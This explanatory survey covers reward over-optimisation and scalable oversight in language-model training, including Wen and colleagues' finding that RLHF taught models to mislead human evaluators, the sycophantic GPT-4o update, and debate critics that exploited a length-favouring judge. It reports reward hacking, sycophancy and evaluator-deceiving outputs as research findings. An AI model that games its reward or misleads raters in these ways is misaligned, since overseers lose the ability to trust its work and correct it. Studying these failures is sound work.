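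Suppose the five models score answer A at 3, 3, 3, 3 and 8, and all score answer B at 3.5. Averaging ranks A higher, by 4 to 3.5, because of one high score. Taking the lowest score ranks B higher, by 3.5 to 3. The third method subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. The variance is 4 for A and 0 for B, so if the multiple is 0.5, A's score falls to 2 and B's stays at 3.5.

Coste and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter gold model and, in some runs, reversed 25% of its labels at random to imitate disagreement among human raters. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, the two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation, but simple averaging over-optimised when the labels were noisy. All three methods beat single reward models, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

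In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but prevented it completely only with a small KL penalty. Preventing it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Ensembles help with errors that differ between reward models. Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels at random, so the reversals gave the five models no shared reason to prefer worse answers. If most raters preferred confident wrong answers to cautious correct ones, all five models could learn that preference, and a penalty for disagreement between them would not correct it.

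### Rare but extreme errors

The KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy close to outputs that the reward model can score accurately. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely when the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

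They split the reward into true quality and an error, and ask how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x². One in a trillion of the starting model's outputs then has an error above a million, and those errors average two million. A policy that writes such outputs once in 100,000 times, and otherwise behaves like the starting model, raises its average reward by about 20, while its average quality is practically unchanged. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.00015, so even a heavy penalty on that divergence barely reduces the gain in reward.

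If the error instead follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 20 requires a KL divergence of at least 200. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed like this and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit.

The first theorem shows that bad policies with high rewards exist, but training may never find them. The researchers also tested two open reward models for heavy tails and found scores mostly consistent with light ones. They then searched for text that one of these models overrated and found little worth exploiting. Using the best example 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

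The reassuring theorem requires errors to be independent of quality as well as light-tailed. The biased judge described earlier had bell-curve errors, which are light-tailed, but still chose worse outputs when given more draws to choose from. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that errors and quality do not seem to be independent in practice.

### When training misleads the evaluators

In all these experiments, the gold labels define what is good. Gao and colleagues note that this leaves out another source of over-optimisation, since people may choose outputs that only appear to match what they want. A policy that exploits this would score well with both the people and the reward model that imitates them.

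Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two models of about seven billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. Both tasks had a reliable measure of correctness. People without a time limit had determined the correct answers to the questions, and the programming problems had an average of 34 tests each.

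For the questions, the model picked one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on general votes in Chatbot Arena. They had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, and the simple reward matched their verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched one another.

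Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The readers could see the passage, and the students could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and no evaluator knew whether an output came from before or after training. An output counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident that it was correct. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

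| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate: before, after | False positive rate: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. For programs, approval and the evaluators' error rate rose by almost the same amount, so if correctness did not change at all, nearly all the extra approvals went to incorrect programs. On questions with the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

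Less effort does not explain the decline. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so the rise in the averages was not due to a few gullible people.

The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Before training, it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which made the mistake obvious. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for. In one case, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

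Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for true correctness and had people judge 160 of the original 250 problems. Correctness improved, and false positives rose much less than under the flawed rewards. This suggests that how much reinforcement learning misleads people depends on what it rewards. In question answering, however, evaluators often found the correctly rewarded model's arguments unconvincing, because its training had not rewarded good explanations.

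The models were small, the time limits were short, and no person judged outputs during training. More time or better tools might have helped the evaluators. Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' skill, so the experiment cannot show how well expertise would protect against the effect.

### A challenge to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report more serious problems with the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found in the code that the question-answering model had seen only the beginning of each passage during training. GPT-4o rated about 86–88% of the shortened passages as insufficient to determine the answer. The reward models had not seen the passages at all. Neither the question-answering model nor the reward models usually had enough information to identify the right answer, and in their reruns the question-answering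 model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model but gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They also used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had fallen slightly in the original set-up. When they kept the newer model and the new prompts but removed the full passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. The missing text therefore accounts for much of the difference, but the other changes also mattered, because accuracy no longer fell even without the full passages.

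They did not repeat the human evaluations and tested only one of the three set-ups. The truncation was less severe in the programming task, where the training code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases. The training code also limited programs to 384 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

The original researchers told the critics that the reward models' flaws were intentional, since real raters with little time cannot check long documents either. That fairly describes some rating work, but the paper presented its method as standard practice and did not mention the missing passages. The question-answering results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary preference training. The measurements of the evaluators are still valid, because people with access to the passage approved more wrong answers from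 the trained model.

The two sets of results are consistent if the outcome depends on what the judge can check. The policy earned more reward by being right when the reward model had access to the passage, but could do so only by sounding right when the reward model did not. Raters are in the same position as the reward model without the passage whenever they judge work whose correctness they cannot assess.

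### Sycophancy and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users, even when they are wrong. It can earn good ratings from people who would recognise the problem if someone pointed it out. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions.

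The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse by favouring agreeable answers. It published no experiment that separated the effects, so the episode does not show how much the ratings contributed.

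OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It went with the users' judgement and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

More raters would not have solved this. OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. With that many people, random errors in the ratings would largely cancel out, but a shared preference for agreeable answers would remain.

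The raters may also have been able to recognise flattery. OpenAI saw within two days of the full release that something was wrong. But a thumbs-up applies to one answer, and an answer that agrees with the user can seem reasonable on its own. The pattern is easier to see across many conversations, which gave the expert testers an advantage.

### How a small bias becomes a large one

Even a slight preference for agreement among raters can change a model a great deal. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that training makes a model more sycophantic exactly when agreeing with false beliefs correlates with a higher weight, exp(reward/β), in the formula for the best policy.

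Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees in 30% of its answers and corrects the user in the rest. If 55% of raters prefer an answer that agrees, the Bradley–Terry formula gives agreement a score 0.2 points higher. Training with β = 0.1 then raises the share of answers that agree to 76%. With β = 0.05, the share reaches 96%. If 55% of raters preferred the correction instead, training with β = 0.1 would reduce the share to about 5%.

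This example gives all agreeing answers the same reward. In practice rewards vary, and Shapira and colleagues show that a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can raise sycophancy under strong optimisation even if corrections score better on average. The result also depends on the starting model, and one that rarely agrees before training ends up much less sycophantic. If it agreed in only one answer in 1,000, the same training with β = 0.1 would raise the rate to just 0.7%.

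In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and the size of the gap predicted whether a model would become more or less sycophantic. They also derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which is a penalty for agreement. Because they define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, a developer applying the correction still needs a way to identify false beliefs. This is easy for arithmetic but much harder for questions that the raters get wrong.

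Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, uses the same kind of formula to conclude more generally that preference training improves results when the learned reward matches true quality but can magnify any mismatch between them.

Other measurements show the same tendency. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), preference training increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. It also increased four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). The increases were fairly small on political questions, at about 4% to 10%. Olmo 3's rise in sycophancy, described earlier, also fits, although its training pairs came from other AI models rather than human raters.

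Sycophancy also makes it harder for people to correct a model. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many safety methods assume human input improves a model's behaviour. If a reviewer wrongly objects to a correct answer and the model gives in, the review introduces an error, and the reviewer may take the model's agreement as confirmation.

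### Why the result can be worse than a ceiling

Below their discernment limit, raters remain as accurate as before, so a policy that reaches the limit should stop improving but keep its gains. This happened with the capped judge.

Wen and colleagues' evaluators became less accurate on the same set of problems, although the model's answers were no better than before. The finding that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to detect could be a side effect of greater ability, but here the mistakes became harder to detect even though the model's ability hardly changed.

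After reinforcement learning, the evaluators judged programs less accurately than someone who rejected every program without reading it. Chandna and colleagues measured the model's accuracy before the training at about 35%, so rejecting everything would have given an error rate of about 35%. The evaluators' error rate was 31.3% before the training and 45.7% after it.

Fresh ratings would not necessarily repair the damage. They work well when the reward model no longer matches people's judgments, because any rater can see the fault, as with the model that turned nearly every word into a heading. But if the policy has learned to produce errors that raters approve, raters will approve them again, and the next reward model will learn from even more examples of them.

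A developer who measures progress by human approval would also miss the problem, because approval rose in all three of Wen and colleagues' set-ups, which would normally be a reason to continue training. Detecting the problem required a measure of correctness that did not depend on the evaluators. An automated detector based on the model's internal activity did little better than guessing on the programs from this experiment, although it had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them.

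It is unclear how often this happens in current systems. The strongest measurements come from small models with flawed training, and the GPT-4o update failed in a way people noticed quickly. In the corrected question-answering run, the same kind of reward model made the policy more accurate when the reward model had the information it needed. So whether training improves the work or only its appearance depends partly on what the judge can check, and developers can change that by giving raters more time, evidence or help.

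## Helping human raters judge work beyond their own ability

The point at which raters can no longer tell better work from worse depends partly on the help they get. Researchers have tried four main kinds of help that leave the judgment to a person.

| Kind of help | What the rater sees | What the rater decides | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | An answer and a model's list of possible faults | Whether each fault is real and how serious it is | Confirming a fault is easier than finding it, and the model reports the faults it can detect |
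| Division into parts | One small part of the task | Whether that part is right | The parts cover everything that matters, and someone can combine the verdicts correctly |
| Division among specialists | A question and one possible answer from the rater's own field | Whether to rule that answer out | Specialists are reliable about their own fields |
| Debate | Two models' arguments for opposing answers | Which side is right | A false claim is easier to expose than to defend |

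### Critiques written by a model

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) describes language models trained to point out flaws in summaries. Raters working alone found a flaw in 54% of the model's own summaries of long passages, while raters given up to eight of the model's critiques found one in 78%.

Those extra flaws might not have been real, so the researchers also had people write summaries and hide a flaw in each. Raters found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers considered 71% of the assisted raters' objections valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted raters', so the critiques led to few extra false objections.

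The model could also detect flaws that it did not describe. Saunders and colleagues had it write two summaries, then chose between them using either its estimate of how likely each was to contain a flaw or its written critiques, with a person deciding which critiques were valid and serious. The estimate picked better summaries, and its advantage did not shrink in larger models. Raters don't benefit from flaws that the model detects but leaves out of its critiques. Part of the estimate's advantage may have come from the model learning to recognise the style of writers whose summaries tended to have faults. On addition and reading-comprehension problems, the critiques did better than the estimate.

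McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to computer code with CriticGPT, the critic that caught more bugs than paid reviewers. To give it known bugs to find, contractors inserted subtle ones into ChatGPT's code and described each one. Raters then scored critiques partly on whether they mentioned the inserted bug. Contractors reviewing code without help spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example. The researchers thought these contractors caught fewer bugs mainly because their reviews were shorter, and secondarily because they lacked some knowledge, for instance of particular Python libraries.

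CriticGPT raised many more false alarms than people did, including bugs that did not exist and trivial complaints. Longer lists of problems included more real bugs but also more false ones. When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it, their reviews were much more thorough than those they wrote alone and had fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, so people improved the result mainly by filtering its comments.

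The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters without critiques marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers as heavily. The 24% covers only answers that the critic flagged, so the comparison overstates how much critiques improved the second raters' judgement. It still suggests that ordinary rating misses faults that people recognise when a critique points them out.

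McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on the assisted ratings, because a full comparison would have been too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but noted that it might not, because a critic could introduce a new bias shared by all the raters who use it.

### Dividing a task into parts

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes iterated amplification, a 2018 method that builds a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier ones. Suppose raters have to judge a summary of a 900-page report that none of them has time to read. Each could check a summary of one chapter against that chapter, and another rater could check the full summary against the chapter summaries.

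This works less well for faults that span more than one part. The last rater will notice that chapter 2 contradicts chapter 19 only if both chapter summaries mention the relevant point. Small errors also accumulate across the parts, as they do when a reward model scores a long solution step by step.

Some questions do not get easier when divided into smaller ones. Saunders and colleagues give the example of asking how to solve climate change. Checking an answer may require answering complex economic questions, which may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

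### Dividing cases between people and AI

Fact-checking is easier to divide. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Google DeepMind researchers asked raters to judge single sentences instead of whole answers, then divided the sentences between people and an AI fact-checker.

The researchers tested the fact-checker on 1,918 sentences written by Google's language model Gemini. Careful raters had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its rating was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for majority votes among ordinary human raters.

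People were more accurate than the fact-checker on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less. They were right 71.3% of the time, and the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time. Using the human votes for those sentences and the fact-checker's ratings for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

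Under this division, people never check the sentences on which the AI is confident. The study's figures imply that the fact-checker was wrong on about 125 of those 1,638 sentences. Even perfect human raters would therefore have raised the overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

The researchers next tested nine forms of help, giving each to a separate group of raters. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individual raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Only one form significantly improved accuracy, raising it to 73.3%. It showed raters search results and quotations from web pages without the AI's reasoning or verdict.

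Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict along with the quoted evidence did better than unassisted raters when the verdict was right but worse when it was wrong, because they relied on the AI too much. Raters who saw only the evidence also did better when the verdict was right, and they did no worse when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help), since a quotation can still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

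In a further experiment, majority votes among raters who saw this evidence were right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this gain, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. By the last round, individual raters without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. The evidence no longer made individual raters more accurate, and showing them the AI's full output, including its confidence, made them significantly less accurate.

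With practice, raters may have learned to find similar evidence themselves, although the study did not test this. The AI's verdicts on the uncertain sentences were right only 60.5% of the time, so relying on them hurt a skilled rater's accuracy more than a novice's. A developer would therefore need to keep testing whether an assistant still helps as raters improve.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

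Some questions draw on several fields, so no single expert can tell whether an answer is right. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes asking each expert only about their own field. Suppose a patient has four possible diagnoses, each from a different specialty. The developers pick one of the specialists at random and ask whether the illness belongs to her field. A cardiologist may be sure that the patient does not have heart disease without knowing the correct diagnosis.

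These rejections are enough to estimate how often an AI is right. If the specialist is reliable, a correct answer never matches the diagnosis she ruled out. A wrong answer matches it one time in three on average, because there are three wrong diagnoses and the specialist was chosen at random. Suppose specialists rule out one diagnosis in each of 300 cases, and the AI chose the rejected diagnosis in 30 of them. Those 30 matches imply about 90 wrong answers, so the AI was right about 70% of the time.

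With K options, and with q as the share of cases in which the AI avoided the rejected option, the formula is:

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

In the example, K is 4 and q is 0.9, which gives 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 0.7.

A rejection carries less information than a correct answer. For an AI that is right 70% of the time on four-option questions, about 386 rejections give as precise an estimate as 100 correct answers. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, matching 100 correct answers takes 7,100 rejections.

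Yin and colleagues generated the rejections from known answers, so their experiments tested the statistical method but not the reliability of real specialists. For a model classifying medical abstracts, the rejections gave an estimated accuracy of 68.8%, close to the 70.4% measured with ordinary labels. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the estimate was 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from ordinary labels, and the typical error was about 16 percentage points. Mistakes by specialists would add to the error. In the 300-case example, each correct AI diagnosis that a specialist wrongly ruled out would lower the estimate by one percentage point.

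The researchers also used such scores to search for better ways of organising an AI system's work. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, although the researchers tried two versions of the score and reported whichever did better.

Single rejections could also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. With four options, a right answer would always earn the reward and a wrong one would earn it two-thirds of the time. Rad and colleagues' model still improved when trained with almost the same reward rates, though much less than with exact rewards. The errors in that experiment were random, and to keep them random here, a developer would have to choose a new specialist at random for each attempt.

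### Debate between two models

In a debate, a second model looks for faults in the first model's argument. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions.

Early results on debate depended on what the judge could see. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, let the debaters read a passage hidden from the judge. Debate helped both human and AI judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the results further. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker AI models in place of human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when only the debaters had the passage,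 but results were mixed when the debaters had no extra information. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from giving judges missing facts.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested debate with judges who were not experts in the subject. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technical developments, and the debaters had no text that the judges couldn't see. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that had a single consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

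The gain from debate is statistically significant but easy to overestimate. The first group started below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen to about 50% if everyone had guessed at random the second time. With about 90 people in that group, a final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

Combining judgements gave better results. When Carro and colleagues pooled people's choices after the debates and gave more weight to confident ones, the groups were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debates. Individual judgements were also more accurate when people were confident. In a larger set, 61.3% of all judgements were right, compared with 75.0% of those with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A developer could train on only the confident judgements, but would have to discard nearly three-quarters of the set. Discussion among the judges after the debate did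 not improve the results.

*Human-AI Complementarity* also tried a one-round debate, showing raters one full argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was not. The debate neither helped nor misled them. It contained twice as much text as the next-longest form of help, and the researchers suspect that many raters ignored it. The researchers also had not trained the model to argue both sides.

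A single critique may work about as well as a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem and another criticise it, with a weaker model as the judge. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models, and almost all of the improvement came from the first critique. If this also holds for human judges, they could skip the rebuttals.

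### When the helper misleads the rater

A model that can explain a fault convincingly may also be able to make a false objection convincing, and the raters who most need help may be the least protected against it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who were unsure of an answer found AI arguments for true and false claims equally persuasive. Arguments for false claims were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. But confidence was a poor guide to the truth, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

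Relying on a single adviser, a setup called consultancy, is especially risky. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that in earlier experiments with human judges, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In Carro and colleagues' study, consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Debate adds an opposing model that can point out what the first model left out.

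A critic helps only if the judge checks its objections. In the three combinations where debate worked for Elasky and colleagues, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge usually tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. One judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in 16–31% with one. Human raters with only a few minutes for each case may also be tempted to skip the checking.

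In most of these experiments, nobody had trained the helpers to persuade the judge. Google DeepMind did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), using mathematics problems and a weaker AI model as the judge. One model learned both to solve problems and, as a critic, to argue that solutions were wrong. The critic earned less reward the more the judge favoured the solver.

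The judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic. Without one, its verdicts became less reliable as training continued, and the solver eventually got worse. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% with rewards based on the correct answers.

This worked only when the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every case, because the judge favoured length. Human raters can also favour length, as the lawyers who compared legal documents did. The researchers think models trained to debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they can also leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle error.

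## Turning human judgement into rubrics and AI judges

Critiques, evidence and debates help a person judge one output at a time. Developers increasingly ask people for a written standard instead. An AI judge applies the standard to many outputs, and its scores become the reward.

The standard may be a single set of principles for every task, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, or a rubric for each prompt. People write some rubrics, but models now write many. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or science question, and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models propose criteria and a further step merges them into one checklist. Ordinary software checks whatever it can match exactly, such as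 a time or a list, and an AI judge checks the rest.

### Scoring two answers

Suppose a user writes, "I take warfarin to prevent blood clots. Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" The rubric has four criteria, and the last one has a negative weight because it describes a mistake.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | 5 | Yes | Yes |
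| Suggests paracetamol as the usual alternative | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises checking with a doctor or pharmacist | 2 | No | Yes |
| Says that an occasional ibuprofen tablet is safe | −4 | No | No |

A common formula, ignoring the minus signs when adding up weights, is:

reward = (weights of good points present + weights of mistakes avoided) / (sum of all weights)

Answer A scores (5 + 3 + 4)/14, or 0.86, and answer B scores 14/14, or 1. Group relative policy optimisation, a popular training method, subtracts the average score for the prompt from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation. With only these two answers, B gets +1 and A gets −1, so the model learns to write more answers like B.

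Now suppose answer A also warns that a headache after a blow to the head could mean bleeding inside the skull and needs urgent care, while answer B also makes the false and dangerous claim that paracetamol is safe in any amount. No criterion covers either point, so the scores stay the same. A fifth criterion worth 5 points for the head-injury warning would put A ahead, by 0.89 to 0.74, but somebody would have to think of that criterion in advance, whereas a doctor comparing the two answers directly would only have to notice the warning.

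### Where human judgement remains

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) divides training into five levels by how much people must still supply as it continues.

| Level | Source of the reward | What people still supply | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | A human answer or judgement for each example | A new answer or judgement every time | Too few judgements, especially in expert fields |
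| L1 | Reward models, rubrics or AI judges that reuse human criteria | The ratings or criteria | Biased or incomplete criteria, over-optimisation |
| L2 | The model's confidence, agreement among its answers, existing references or observed results | Most tasks and environments | Reinforcing shared mistakes, passing incomplete tests in unintended ways |
| L3 | As in L2, with tasks that change or appear during training | Broad goals, limits and starting conditions | Invalid tasks, or tasks that are too easy or too hard |
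| L4 | Feedback, tasks and policy that develop together | Intent, safety limits and independent oversight | All the parts adapting to one another while outside measures stall |

RLHF covers the first two levels, since people compare outputs (L0) and a reward model reuses their judgements (L1). In the warfarin example, a doctor's comparison is at L0 and the rubric is at L1. Rewarding whichever answer the model gives most often would be at L2.

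The levels describe who does the work, not how reliable the result is. People make fewer judgements at L1 than at L0, but each one affects more answers. A rater who overlooks the head-injury warning affects one comparison, while leaving it out of the rubric affects the grading of every answer to that prompt.

### A better judge with an incomplete rubric

A rater with two minutes cannot check a long answer against 20 criteria, but an AI judge can do so millions of times and may know more about the subject. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how much the judge's quality matters. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models then checked whether the trained model deserved the credit it had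 begun to earn during training.

On medical questions, the share of new credit that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weaker judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit for half of a two-part criterion or accepting an answer that only mentioned the right topic.

The stronger judge could not make up for what the rubrics left out. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded things an answer should contain, which are easier to list than all the ways an answer can be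 misleading or bloated.

No person compared the answers, so the size of the decline is uncertain. The trained model's score on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, kept rising with the stronger judge. But about three-quarters of HealthBench's weight also rewards content that should be present, so the test may miss the same faults. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether adding more penalties would solve the problem.

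### When a model writes the standard

Writing a standard takes a different ability from applying one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on tasks with known answers. In one task, a model was given 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and either judged the words one at a time or listed all those that fit. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 score of 0.77 when judging and 0.48 when listing, where a score of 1 means that the model found every correct word and included no wrong ones.

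The gap also appeared in tests for computer programs. Qwen models that judged programs fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90, wrote tests that accepted only 19–42% of correct programs. The models often got the expected output wrong or invented a requirement.

Omissions are also hard to find afterwards. Models reviewing an answer key flagged a wrongly included item six to seven times as often as a missing one. To flag a missing item, a reviewer has to think of it unaided. When Chen and colleagues used model-written keys as rewards, the trained model's accuracy was 1.9 percentage points lower than with a complete key. On a synonym task the drop was 18.5 points, although the dictionary used as the standard was itself incomplete.

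Much of this weakness disappears when there is a simple rule. Smaller Qwen models scored about 0.98 or higher when they wrote the rule as a short program instead of listing the words. Letting GPT-5.1 reason first raised its listing score from 0.67 to 0.98. But reasoning did not improve the program tests GPT-5.1 wrote, and it only narrowed the gap for Claude Opus 4.8. Good medical advice does not follow from a short rule either, so writing a rubric for it is probably more like writing program tests than listing words.

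*RubricBench* (2026) found that the best method for generating rubrics covered only 53.8% of the criteria in human-written ones, even though it started from general criteria people had chosen. In one case, the user asked for something impossible. The human rubric required the answer to say so, while the model's rubric checked for particular software libraries. The coverage figure gives no credit for useful criteria that appear only in the model's rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved AI judges' accuracy by an average of 27% on 1,147 difficult comparisons. Giving the models more computing time did not close the gap.

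### Gains in fiction and health advice

A short rubric can still support a long period of improvement. *Rubric Curriculum RL* describes training Qwen3-4B to write short fiction, using a frozen copy of the model as judge. The judge compared stories in pairs, one criterion at a time. Every 100 training steps, the researchers added a new criterion, which received half the total weight while the earlier ones shared the rest.

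They did this because a single criterion soon stopped being useful. When they trained on one alone, such as plot coherence, the stories kept improving by that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. Improvement levelled off within a few hundred steps with a fixed rubric, but continued past 1,000 with the changing one.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's 70.5% of the time. The other results for fiction come from AI judges. On one benchmark, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories 73.9% of the time. On another, GPT-5.2 preferred them 69.3% of the time, DeepSeek V3.2 65.4% and Claude 4.5 Opus 59.2%.

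The method also raised the model's HealthBench score by 14.6%, and by 25.4% on a subset whose criteria several medical professionals had validated. An AI judge applied these criteria. The researchers had built their 13 training criteria from HealthBench's rubrics, so they were training the model directly toward the test's standard.

Nobody rated the stories during training, and the judge was no stronger than the model was at the start. Human criteria and the model's own judgement were therefore enough to improve its writing considerably. The result does not show that the model wrote better than the people who chose the criteria. The model won only 40% of its comparisons with the larger Qwen3-8B.

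### What AI judges miss

A judge can also be worse at a task than the model it trains. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to judge another model's solutions to calculus problems. GPT-4o scored 42% on the qualifying test for the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. The other model scored 50% before training on GPT-4o's verdicts and 67% afterwards. Integrals suit this approach because solutions are easy to check by differentiating them.

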